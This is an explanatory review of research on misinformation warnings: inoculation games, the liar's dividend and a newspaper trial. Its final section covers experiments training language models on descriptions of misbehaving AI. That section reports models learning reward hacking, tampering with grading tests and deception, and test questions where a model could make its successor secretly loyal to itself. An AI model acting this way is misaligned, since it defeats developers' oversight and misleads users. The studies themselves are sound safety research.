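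A better measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering, and the reader with d′ = 1.5 would score about 0.86. It uses only the order of the ratings, so moving a threshold hardly affects it. Higham and colleagues applied it to a trial of Bad News with about 1,200 players, in which the original researchers had reported that ratings fell more for false items than for true ones. The AUC was 0.82 before the game and 0.83 after it, a difference that chance could explain. A measure of bias that runs from −1 to 1 rose from 0.11 to 0.25, which means the players had become more suspicious.

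### Reanalysing the games

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, did the same for five papers on Bad News and Go Viral!, with 17,867 participants in eight groups of players and five control groups. Discrimination improved by 0.17 standard deviations among players and 0.09 in the control groups, a difference well within the range of chance. Bias towards answering "false" rose by 0.57 among players and 0.16 in the control groups, a statistically significant difference. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games make people doubt all news and may be counterproductive.

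In the largest of the studies, 13,564 people who played Bad News online became slightly better at telling true from false, with the AUC rising from 0.88 to 0.91. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the test items. The only two true items were about major news events and were so plainly true that a more suspicious player would still believe them. The three false items, which the researchers had written, were more ambiguous, so added suspicion lowered their ratings. This would raise the AUC even though the measure is designed to exclude bias. The study also had no control group.

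A game about fake news could make people doubt real news for several reasons. It may remind them that fakes exist, as a general warning does. The tests may also contribute to the effect, since most included more false items than true ones, and participants could have learned that "false" was usually the right answer. But the Go Viral! trials used equal numbers, and their players became more suspicious too. The games may also succeed in teaching people to notice techniques that real news uses as well. Reputable newspapers run emotional headlines and polarised stories, so a player who has learned to notice emotional language will find plenty of it in accurate reports.

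The evidence against any improvement in skill is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Its reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.22 to 0.38 standard deviations for the games' effect on discrimination, so the data are compatible with a useful benefit, almost as large as the estimated rise in suspicion. The added suspicion may also be temporary. In one of the reanalysed experiments, it had disappeared after nine weeks, except among people the researchers had tested repeatedly in the meantime.

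### The larger meta-analyses

Proponents of inoculation have since replied with a reanalysis of 33 experiments covering 37,025 participants, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). They found that both games and videos consistently made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, and that neither made people more sceptical overall.

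*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reports nearly the opposite from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. It is a network meta-analysis, which can compare treatments that no single trial compared directly. Inoculation, media-literacy training and writing letters to older people all made participants stricter without improving their ability to tell true news from false. Paying people improved that ability and did not make them stricter. Perhaps people can judge news better than they usually do but need a reason to make the effort.

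Part of the disagreement comes from which studies each analysis included. The network meta-analysis covers many treatments, and inoculation is a small part of it. Its supplement lists 729 inoculated people among the 19,260 in the main analysis, compared with 5,015 who received media-literacy training. A larger analysis that included follow-up tests had 2,711 inoculated people, plus 1,466 who received inoculation with feedback. Its overall sample is almost as large as Simchon and colleagues', but it has far less evidence about inoculation.

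Simchon's co-authors include van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, two leading advocates of inoculation, and Stafford notes that all 33 experiments they analysed came from the same extended research group. He praises the analysis, which had open data and a plan registered in advance, and says it moved him back towards believing that inoculation works. But if the experiments share a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically clear signs of being false, combining them will not remove it. Stafford contrasts them with the independent experiment by Hoes and colleagues, which he says found that inoculation made people more suspicious but no more skilled. That comparison is weak, because Hoes and colleagues did not test inoculation games or videos.

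Inoculation teaches people to recognise manipulation rather than falsehood, so a trial's results depend on its test items. If the false items use the six techniques taught in the game Bad News and the true items do not, players can become better at telling them apart. This improvement is real, but it may not carry over to true stories with alarming headlines or to false ones in neutral language, such as a deepfake of a politician calmly announcing a policy. The same training could therefore improve people's ability to tell true from false in one set of trials and only make them more suspicious in another, even if both analyses are correct.

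The statistical methods also differ. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates an effect for each experiment and uses data from the others to make that estimate more precise. With 33 experiments, they can detect a much smaller benefit than Modirrousta-Galian and Higham could with eight groups of players. A modest improvement in discrimination is therefore compatible with both results. The results on bias are harder to reconcile, because the smaller analysis found a clear increase and the larger one found none.

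The network meta-analysis used d′, which requires "true" or "false" answers, so the researchers had to convert ratings to fit. On scales with a midpoint, they recoded midpoint answers as missing and left out participants with missing values. Together, these exclusions removed 28% of the data. This matters for inoculation because the game trials usually used seven-point scales, where people who are unsure would naturally answer 4. If training moves people from 4 to 3, or from 5 to 4, dropping the 4s could distort the estimate in either direction. Also, d′ is independent of the threshold only if the two curves are equally wide, and when they aren't, a change in suspicion can look like a change in skill.

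Other reviews provide less evidence than their size suggests. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* covers 40 studies and 85,373 participants, but its outcomes are belief in misleading content and willingness to share it, so it cannot show whether people became more skilled at spotting misinformation or just more suspicious. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies and found that inoculation lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of real information by 0.20. Average ratings have the faults that Higham and colleagues describe, but suspicion alone would lower ratings of real information, so the rise is some evidence of a real benefit.

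*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports a trial suggesting that training might help people spot false statements without making them more suspicious of true ones. One of the inoculations tested, which focused on accuracy, made participants better at recognising false statements in favour of delaying climate action. It barely changed their judgements of true statements on either side of the argument. The improvement was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, and comes from an exploratory analysis.

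Pfänder and Altay are working on a meta-analysis that could help settle the dispute because it applies one method to many kinds of intervention. Their plan, *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), also uses d′ and c and drops midpoint answers. In *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (June 2025), they presented the 13 experiments they had processed so far and concluded that it was not yet clear whether interventions improve discrimination or only make people more sceptical. None of the 13 tested an inoculation game or video, and no final results appear to have been published.

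Inoculation probably makes people modestly better at sorting the kinds of items researchers have used in their tests. It is still uncertain whether it also helps them sort the news they actually see, and whether it makes them more suspicious. Independent trials using realistic items, half of them true and half false, would do more to answer these questions than another analysis of the existing data.

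### Lessons about generative AI

Few of these trials concern AI. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested a short lesson on generative AI. In November 2023 they randomly divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups. One group watched a two-minute video showing how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news article about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes, with a realistic photograph. The second watched a similar video in which the same tools produced a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. The third watched no video.

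Participants then looked at eight news items, four genuine and four AI-made fakes, each with a headline and a picture, and said whether the event had ever happened. People who had seen the video about disinformation had 16% higher odds of answering "no" than the control group, which is a little under four percentage points when answers are split about evenly. The increase did not differ detectably between genuine and fake items, and people who had seen the video were no better at telling the two apart. When Tulin and colleagues asked viewers about the video, most said it had scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe.

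The video about art had a slightly smaller effect, which could be due to chance. But the difference between the two video groups was not significant either, so the experiment cannot show whether the warning about disinformation caused the doubt or seeing what the tools can do was enough.

The evidence of added suspicion is also less certain than the headline result suggests. That analysis apparently treated more than 7,000 answers as independent even though each person gave eight, which makes an effect look more certain than it is. When Tulin and colleagues calculated a bias score for each person, the average leaned towards "fake" by 0.07 in the control group and by 0.22 among those who had seen the disinformation video, but the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant.

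The test was also very hard. Average d′ was 0.15, so a reader with a neutral threshold would catch 53% of the fakes and wrongly reject 47% of the genuine items. With scores this close to chance, a lesson could hardly have lowered them but could have raised them a lot. This one probably didn't help because it explained what AI can do but not how to recognise the results. In McGuire's terms, viewers received the forewarning without the refutation. The Bad News results are therefore weak evidence about this kind of lesson, which is closer to the deepfake notices and to ordinary news reports about AI.

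The control group, who saw no video, also leaned slightly towards "fake", but their average of 0.07 was too small to distinguish from no bias. Tulin and colleagues nevertheless suggest, based on this lean, that years of such reports may already have made people suspicious.

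## Evidence from outside the survey: news readers, politicians and disputed footage

People's answers to a researcher a few minutes after a warning may not predict what they do later. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, could observe both because they ran their experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (SZ), a Munich newspaper that records what its subscribers read. SZ had about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024, and beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes* compares it to The New York Times and The Guardian. One of the four researchers is a data scientist at the newspaper.

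### A quiz for newspaper readers

In February and March 2025, the SZ invited readers to take a quiz, emailing its subscribers and showing a pop-up window to 1% of visitors to its website. The 17,199 people who took it got one of two versions at random. One showed three pairs of pictures and asked which of them AI had generated. The other showed only real photographs and asked which countries they came from. Both groups spent about four minutes on a picture quiz from the same newspaper, so any later difference between them should be due to the questions about AI.

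People answered 88% of the geography questions correctly but only 28% of the questions about AI. Each AI question had four possible answers (left, right, both or neither), so random guesses would have been correct about 25% of the time.

The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It lowered trust by about 0.1 standard deviations on an index covering six news outlets and social media platforms. Trust in the SZ also fell, but only by 0.02 points from an average of 2.91 out of 3.

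The researchers could match about 6,000 participants to their browsing and subscription records. Over the next three days, the AI quiz increased visits to the SZ by about 2.5% compared with the geography quiz. The difference then shrank, and from the sixth day it was too small to distinguish from chance. There was no clear difference in subscriptions after two months, but after five months about 2.9% of the AI quiz group had cancelled, compared with about 4.1% of the geography group. Campante and colleagues estimate that keeping these subscribers is worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

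Both effects are statistically significant but imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.3% to 4.6% for visits, and from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points for cancellations.

### Trusting a newspaper less and reading it more

Campante told beSpacific's source that the trial began with an economist's hunch that trustworthiness becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. In the model he and his colleagues built on this idea, readers want accurate information and prefer sources that make smaller errors. AI fakes increase everyone's errors, but a good newspaper can limit the increase by checking its pictures.

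Suppose that relying on the newspaper gives a reader an error of 1 unit, and relying on social media gives an error of 3. Fakes then add 1 unit to the newspaper's error and 2 to social media's. The newspaper's error has doubled, so it makes sense to trust it less. But its advantage over social media has grown from 2 units to 3, so it also makes sense to read it more. A survey question about trust measures how reliable people think a source is, whereas their choice of what to read depends on how it compares with the alternatives.

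The rise in visits fits this explanation because it was concentrated among people who had found the quiz hard, though the researchers did not assign difficulty at random and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The amount readers said they would pay for the newspaper fits less well, because it should have risen if they valued the newspaper more, but it did not change.

Alternatively, the quiz may have worked as an advertisement for the SZ. Readers learned that fakes are hard to spot, and also that the SZ was taking the problem seriously. A warning from a government or a technology company would not have promoted the newspaper in this way, and might have lowered trust without leading anyone to read a newspaper.

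The trial also provides little evidence about people who don't already have a newspaper they trust. About 94% of those who took the quiz were subscribers, and nearly half were 60 or older. Among the matched participants, those who had rarely visited the site before did not visit more often afterwards. Someone who gets most news from anonymous clips might respond to the same quiz by ignoring the news altogether. The researchers could not see what participants read elsewhere, and they did not test whether the quiz made anyone better at telling real pictures from fakes.

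Doubts about a news outlet's own pictures can also hurt the outlet. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI-made image. On average, the image used made little difference to whether people wanted the outlet's newsletter. But many people mistook the real photograph for an AI-made one, and demand was about 10 percentage points lower among people who thought the image was AI-made, even when it was authentic. Adena and colleagues conclude that these beliefs drive behaviour. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the images, not the beliefs, so people who already disliked the outlet may have been more likely to suspect it of using AI.

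It is unclear how long the effects on SZ readers' attitudes last, or whether they would appear again. A further survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust in any of the six outlets. The estimate for concern was precise enough to rule out an increase as large as the one in 2025.

A much larger trial took place in autumn 2025 with about 150,000 SZ subscribers, according to AEA RCT Registry's *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025). The newspaper emailed one group an article and quiz on how to spot deepfake videos, emailed a second group an unrelated article, and sent a third group nothing. With about 50,000 people in each group, the trial should give a much more precise estimate of the effect on reading and cancellations, but Campante and colleagues did not include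 the results in their July 2026 presentation. The trial cannot isolate the effect of the warning, because the article also taught readers how to spot fakes.

### How public awareness could help liars

SZ readers could respond to doubt by turning to a source they trusted, but a politician caught on tape hopes that doubt will make the public give up on finding out the truth. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) introduced the term "liar's dividend" for the politician's benefit, and argued that it would grow "in proportion to success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes". If they are right, even an accurate and well-meant warning helps politicians dismiss real footage.

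*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) turns the idea into a calculation using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let f be the share of recordings that people believe to be fake, and suppose a detection program passes a share m of fakes and a share g of genuine recordings. The probability that a recording is fake after it passes is mf / (mf + g(1 − f)). A liar can exploit this remaining doubt when the recording is genuine.

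If the program passes 20% of fakes and 95% of genuine recordings, people who believe that 5% of recordings are fake would put the chance that a passed recording is fake at about 1%. If a warning persuades them that 40% are fake, that chance rises to about 12%. Without the program, the two figures would be 5% and 40%.

Whether the extra doubt is a mistake depends on how many recordings are fake. If 40% are, the warning has corrected a dangerous misconception and the liar benefits from the existence of fakes, but if only 5% are, the liar benefits from the warning. Most warnings do not give a figure, so readers have to guess.

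Cameras that digitally sign each recording could reduce the problem, because nobody could plausibly deny a signed recording. But as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, once most genuine recordings are signed, people will have more reason to doubt unsigned ones. Many of the recordings that politicians most want to deny could be unsigned, because someone who leaks a secret recording may have to remove anything that identifies the device.

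### Experiments with politicians' denials

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal over an insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. In two of the experiments, some participants read a report of the remark and others watched it on video.

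Some participants then read a response, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely claimed that the report was fake news or that the video was a deepfake. In one version the politician argued that it is hard to know what is true, and in another the politician blamed political opponents. In most of the experiments, the comparison group saw no response.

Both versions of the denial worked against written reports. Pooled across four experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a denial. The denials won over some supporters of both parties.

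Denials were much less effective against video than against text, even though Chesney and Citron had been writing about recordings. The appeal to uncertainty had no detectable effect in either video experiment. The attack on opponents had none in February 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. Part of the gap between text and video may come from the wording. It may be easier to believe that a report is wrong than that somebody went to the trouble of faking a video.

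One possible reason for the change between 2021 and 2022 is that more people had heard of deepfakes. The share who had not heard of them fell from 22% to 8%. But greater awareness should have helped the appeal to uncertainty most, and that version still failed. The second experiment also took place just after the 2022 elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger, and it recruited people through a different survey company.

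The written reports also provide little evidence that widespread fakes give liars a new advantage. In another experiment, with 2,996 people, Schiff and colleagues compared a claim of misinformation with a plain denial and an apology. The claim of misinformation gained the politician 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference that could be due to chance. Politicians were issuing plain denials long before anyone warned about deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials may have become more effective because people now doubt so much of what they read, but their experiments could not test this.

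A later experiment did find a dividend for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

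This difference is large, but the apology may have contributed as much to it as the lie. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, and every group in the experiment saw a response, so the two effects can't be separated. In the researchers' analysis, the belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in ratings. The participants were mostly students and had probably never heard of either politician, whereas half of the videos in the American experiments were somewhat familiar to viewers. Denial may work better when people know nothing else about the speaker.

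People other than the politician shown can also discredit real footage. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed participants a real political speech about the European Union's Green Deal, followed by a bogus fact-check that labelled the speech as containing misinformation or the video as a deepfake. Either label made the video less credible, and the effect was still present three days later among the 788 people who took part in the second survey. Participants found the deepfake label less believable than the misinformation label, and neither changed their views on the policies in the speech.

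Neither Schiff and colleagues nor Grohmann and colleagues found that a false denial by itself lowered trust in the media in general. The one exception was in the American experiments, where trust was lower after a false denial than after an apology. The apology may have led to higher trust because the politician had confirmed that the report was true.

All of these experiments measure the effect of claiming that something is fake. None varied whether participants had received a warning about deepfakes beforehand, so they leave Chesney and Citron's central claim untested. A direct test would give a random half of participants a general warning, show everyone the same genuine recording and the same denial, and compare how many in each half believed the denial.

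### Genuine recordings that people called fake

Public figures were already making such denials when few people had heard of deepfakes, without relying on public knowledge of AI. Schiff and colleagues cite two from 2017. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed recordings of his insulting remarks about women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were genuine. Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by talking about "fake photos".

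One Sudanese politician did appeal to what the public knew about AI. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, describes a leaked recording from the summer of 2023 in which Mubarak Ardol and two others spoke about the country's 2018 revolution and its leading figures in ways that caused outrage. On 16 July, Ardol posted a statement calling the recording AI-made. He argued that samples of the speakers' voices were publicly available and that the technology had advanced enough for anyone to imitate even the dead. Investigations showed that the recording was authentic.

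Hardly anyone seems to have believed Ardol. Among 105 of the most-liked comments under the statement, 91.4% expressed distrust and 1.9% accepted it. Many commenters argued that no AI could imitate the recording's inside jokes, local slang, overlapping voices and the satellite navigation system in the background. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but would be much weaker now.

The comments suggest that people were judging Ardol as much as the audio. Mohamed found a similar pattern in March 2024, when an Israeli presenter posted a fake recording of Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, apparently ordering attacks on civilians. Most commenters distrusted the post, but only about 10% of the reasons they gave concerned AI, while 37% concerned the presenter's reputation or motives. The most-liked comments are not a representative sample of public opinion, and people who were persuaded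 might have had no reason to comment. Still, the comments show a limit of the formula above, which treats every denial alike.

The timing suggests that talk about AI can give people an excuse before fakes become common. The earliest AI fake that Mohamed records from the Sudanese war is a series of clips imitating the voice of former president Omar al-Bashir. It dates from October 2023, three months after Ardol's denial. Ardol could have learned about voice cloning from a warning, or just as easily from an advertisement or a joke video, and the statement doesn't show which.

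Opponents of the person on screen sometimes dismiss real footage as fake. In March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, supporters of Ukraine called a video of Vladimir Putin a deepfake because of a glitch as his hand moved towards a microphone. Hameleers and Marquart report that the video was authentic. Both sides had been accusing each other of disinformation, which gave viewers plenty of reason to suspect a trick, and it is impossible to say how much warnings about deepfakes contributed.

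According to Schiff and colleagues, an allegation that a video showing Gabon's president in good health was a deepfake helped provoke a failed military coup. The video's authenticity remained in dispute, so this case may not belong with the others. If the video was genuine, this would be the most serious example of harm from this kind of doubt.

Lawyers have tried the argument too. Prosecutors charged Guy Reffitt with bringing a handgun to the United States Capitol during the attack on 6 January 2021. According to the encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend*, his lawyer suggested that some of the evidence might be AI-generated. The jury convicted him anyway. Courts have an advantage over voters in such disputes, since they can hear from the people who made the recording and compare it with other evidence.

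Such doubts can also burden people who have nothing to deny. In March 2026, The New York Times reported that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had posted a "proof of life" video at a time when AI was making people doubt what was real. By then, convincing fakes were so easy to make that viewers would probably have been suspicious without any warning.

### Warnings or fakes as the source of distrust

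False information makes up very little of what people read and watch, yet public concern about it, as Tulin and colleagues note, is fairly high. This is one reason to think that distrust comes more from talk about fakes than from seeing them. If it came mainly from seeing fakes, toning down warnings would not help much. Hameleers and Marquart argue that discussion of disinformation is probably more common than disinformation itself, and note that some scholars consider the alarm a moral panic. Mohamed concludes that AI-made disinformation in Sudan was still limited and that unfounded suspicion of real footage was making the uncertainty worse.

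But low average exposure does not show that warnings cause the concern. One famous fake can make millions of people suspicious, and politicians who call accurate reports fake probably make people suspicious too. Some of the distrust has other sources. When Chesney and Citron coined their term, they noted that distrust of traditional news had been growing in recent years, and that President Trump and like-minded broadcasters had stoked it.

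Repeated surveys could help show that warnings cause distrust if distrust rose with the number of warnings and not with the number of fakes. The experiments by Schiff and colleagues provide a rough series. In their comparison groups, the share of people who said they trusted the media was 28% in February 2021, 33% that spring and 23% in November 2022, while awareness of deepfakes was growing. The last figure is the lowest, but trust had risen five points between the first two samples, only a few months apart, so such figures can move considerably for other reasons. Nobody measured how many warnings or fakes these people had seen.

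Even the SZ trial cannot separate worry caused by a warning from worry caused by seeing fakes. Its quiz conveyed the warning that fakes are hard to spot by showing readers fakes they failed to spot. A third group that read the same message without seeing any AI-made pictures would have shown how much of the worry came from the message alone.

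## Experiments that train language models on descriptions of dangerous AI

Training on a warning can make a language model dangerous only if it teaches the model more than how to write similar warnings. An article reporting that AI systems deceive their makers contains no example of an AI deceiving a user, so the model would have to learn the behaviour from the description alone.

### From description to behaviour

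Researchers call this step out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the text the model is working from. Suppose someone asks a model who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and tells it to answer immediately. If it replies "Camilo José Cela", it has presumably combined two facts from its training, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year's prize.

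Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether language models can learn a behaviour from a description of it. They fine-tuned models, meaning they trained them a little further, on a small set of text describing seven invented chatbots. One of these, Pangolin, is made by a company called Latent AI and answers in German. The researchers then asked the models how Latent AI's chatbot would respond to "What's the weather like today?" To succeed, a model had to reply in German, although the question didn't mention Pangolin or German and the training text contained none of Pangolin's answers.

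The models failed when the training text repeated each description in the same words. When it contained 300 paraphrases of each description, they began to succeed if the question named the chatbot, and sometimes even if it named only the company. Larger models did better. A warning that appears once on an obscure website may therefore have no effect on a model's behaviour, but a famous warning might, because journalists and bloggers paraphrase it hundreds of times.

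Post-training gives a model many examples of an assistant behaving well, which can conflict with descriptions of dangerous AI in its pretraining text. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) imagine a model whose pretraining text predicts that AI systems will stage a coup in 2028. Its example conversations all date from 2023 or earlier and show only harmless behaviour. In 2028, the model could follow either the prediction or the examples.

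They studied such conflicts by training a chat model on conversations in which the assistant always refused to give medical advice, and on statements that it should give advice about certain body parts. The statements shifted its answers, but only by about as much as raising a 1% chance of giving advice to 3%. In a second task, the effect grew surprisingly little as models went from 330 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to 175 billion.

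### Why text about AI might matter more

Stories about dishonest AI are more likely to make a chatbot dishonest than a novel about a dishonest banker is, because developers tell the chatbot that it is an AI assistant, often at the start of every conversation. The novel is unlikely to have this effect, since nobody tells the chatbot that it is a banker.

Models can also pick up a whole character from a few details. In a mid-2026 interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Evans described a model trained on harmless personal facts that matched Adolf Hitler's tastes, such as a favourite soup or composer. After training, the model began to identify itself as Hitler, though the data would have passed a thorough safety check.

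The name "self-fulfilling misalignment" comes from Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, Turner (2025) argued that training a powerful model on a blog post that says powerful AI will probably have bad goals makes the model more likely to develop such goals. Some readers objected that a highly capable system would discover the uses of deception even if developers carefully cleaned its training data. Turner replied that the concern was what a model tends to do, not what it knows about deception. Turner called for experiments and changes to training, but did not want pessimists to stop writing. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner said the problem was still "pretty hypothetical".

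The harm from training models on descriptions of dangerous AI could become more serious as models improve. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger has noted that future models may group themselves with superhuman AIs, which people have described in far darker terms than they have used for present-day assistants.

### Invented documents about Claude

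In January 2025, shortly before Turner's post, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training or on a task without doing what the user wanted. The researchers had a Claude model write two large sets of synthetic documents that resembled ordinary pretraining material. One set described a world in which Claude always reward hacks when it gets the chance, and the other described a world in which it never does. Both sets discussed the behaviour without showing examples of it. The researchers then took several models that had only been pretrained and trained each on one of the two sets.

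Each model responded to requests that it could cheat on, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone, where it could exaggerate the features and play down the faults. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the "always" documents and fell to 3.5% after training on the "never" documents. In Claude Haiku, which is from a separate line of models, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the "always" documents and fell to 2.9% with the "never" documents. One of the other models showed no rise, and Hu and colleagues do not know why.

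The two sets of documents used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so their claims about Claude were probably what mattered. Documents can evidently discuss a bad behaviour at length without encouraging it.

Much of this cheating was mild. To test for more serious cheating, the researchers gave the models programming problems along with the grading code, which had a flaw that let a model replace the test with one that always passes. After a light round of training that taught the Haiku models only the format of answers, the version trained on the "always" documents tried to exploit the flaw in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the version trained on neither set.

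More realistic post-training removed most of these effects. Every method the researchers tried reduced tampering with the tests to zero or nearly zero, and all but one removed the increase in deception. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some could be due to chance. The researchers tested training on examples separately from reinforcement learning (rewarding a model's own good answers), and they expect that using both, as developers do, would remove more of the effects.

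Another of their experiments suggests that post-training can hide an effect without erasing it. After training on examples of helpful behaviour, the models hardly ever reasoned about how to maximise reward. The researchers then put them in a setting that rewarded both cheating and honest work. All of the models cheated more, but those trained earlier on the "always" documents reasoned about reward far more often than the rest.

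Hu and colleagues caution that their training was unnaturally intensive. The "always" documents contained about 150 million tokens (words or word fragments), and the researchers trained the models on them three times in a single block at the end of pretraining. They concluded that the results did not indicate an immediate safety concern for the models of the time.

### Pretraining with different text about AI

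In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text throughout pretraining, which is closer to how warnings normally enter a model. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, a stage called midtraining.

The researchers prepared four mixes of data:

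- ordinary text, with whatever it happened to contain about AI;
- filtered text, from which a program had removed documents that matched a list of terms about AI, 9.3% of the web text, and put other documents in their place;
- ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave, making up about 1% of the total;
- ordinary text plus a similar amount of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well.

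The synthetic documents, here called bad and good stories, included fiction, news articles, research papers and film summaries. Each described an AI making a choice and explained the AI's reasons.

The researchers tested the models with 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers, one of them clearly misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the model's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, podcasts and the scenario *AI 2027*, and the stories retold the situations in these questions. It wrote the other 1,503 from a textbook on AI safety. No stories matched these questions, so the researchers could use them to test whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the added text.

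The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers before and after post-training. It also includes models trained on the stories only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of which were stories.

| Text about AI | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
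| Filtered out | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Bad stories throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Bad stories in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 | 38 |
| Bad stories at the very end | 74 | 68 | 46 | 39 |
| Good stories throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Good stories at the very end | 1 | 1 | 15 | 13 |

Tice and colleagues conclude that writing about AI causes self-fulfilling misalignment. Their results before post-training give this some support. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 45% to 31% when the researchers filtered out discussion of AI, and rose to 51% when they added stories about AI behaving badly throughout pretraining. But the rise appeared only on questions about situations that the stories had retold. On questions drawn from textbooks, the rate was 40% with or without the stories.

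After post-training, the model trained on bad stories throughout pretraining chose the misaligned answer 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. It also did better on the textbook questions and under every instruction the researchers tried. Tice and colleagues suggest that heavy exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as earlier research had found with toxic text. If so, warnings spread through the pretraining data could make a model safer after post-training.

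The models that received bad stories late are evidence against that comforting conclusion. They gave far more misaligned answers before post-training, including on the textbook questions, and were still about ten percentage points worse than the ordinary model afterwards. The effect of timing is hard to explain. Two models received the same midtraining text, including bad stories, and differed only in that one had already received five billion tokens of such stories. That extra exposure apparently reduced misaligned answers from 67% to 51%. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

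Public warnings are scattered across the web, so the models trained with stories throughout their data probably give a better estimate of the warnings' effect. But developers choose midtraining text for its quality, so they might well favour long, careful essays about the dangers of AI.

The scores of 45% and 51% are also close to the 50% a model would get by guessing. The ordinary model had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the list. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders, so this tendency pulls the score towards 50% and may explain some of the gap between the ordinary and filtered models. It cannot explain the scores of 67% and 74%, which are the study's clearest evidence that stories about misbehaving AI can make a model choose misbehaviour.

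Choosing an answer is also much easier than carrying out a plan, and these models were too weak for tests that required them to act. Their post-training was fairly light, and its safety examples dealt mainly with dangerous requests and toxic language rather than with AI systems seeking power. Commercial post-training can be much more extensive. When the researchers gave the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and told it to be helpful, harmless and honest, it chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time, although its training data presumably included many warnings about AI risk.

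### Adding good stories or removing bad ones

Adding stories about AI behaving well had a much larger effect than filtering. It reduced misaligned answers from 45% to 9% on the article questions and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, and much of the benefit remained after post-training. Adding about half a billion tokens of these stories at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well as spreading ten times that amount throughout. Filtering the data as well made little further difference, so a developer worried about warnings in the training data may not need to remove them.

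Tice and colleagues suggest this is because their good stories often describe an AI that considers doing something harmful, sees the attraction and decides against it. A model trained on filtered text has hardly any examples of an AI in that position, good or bad.

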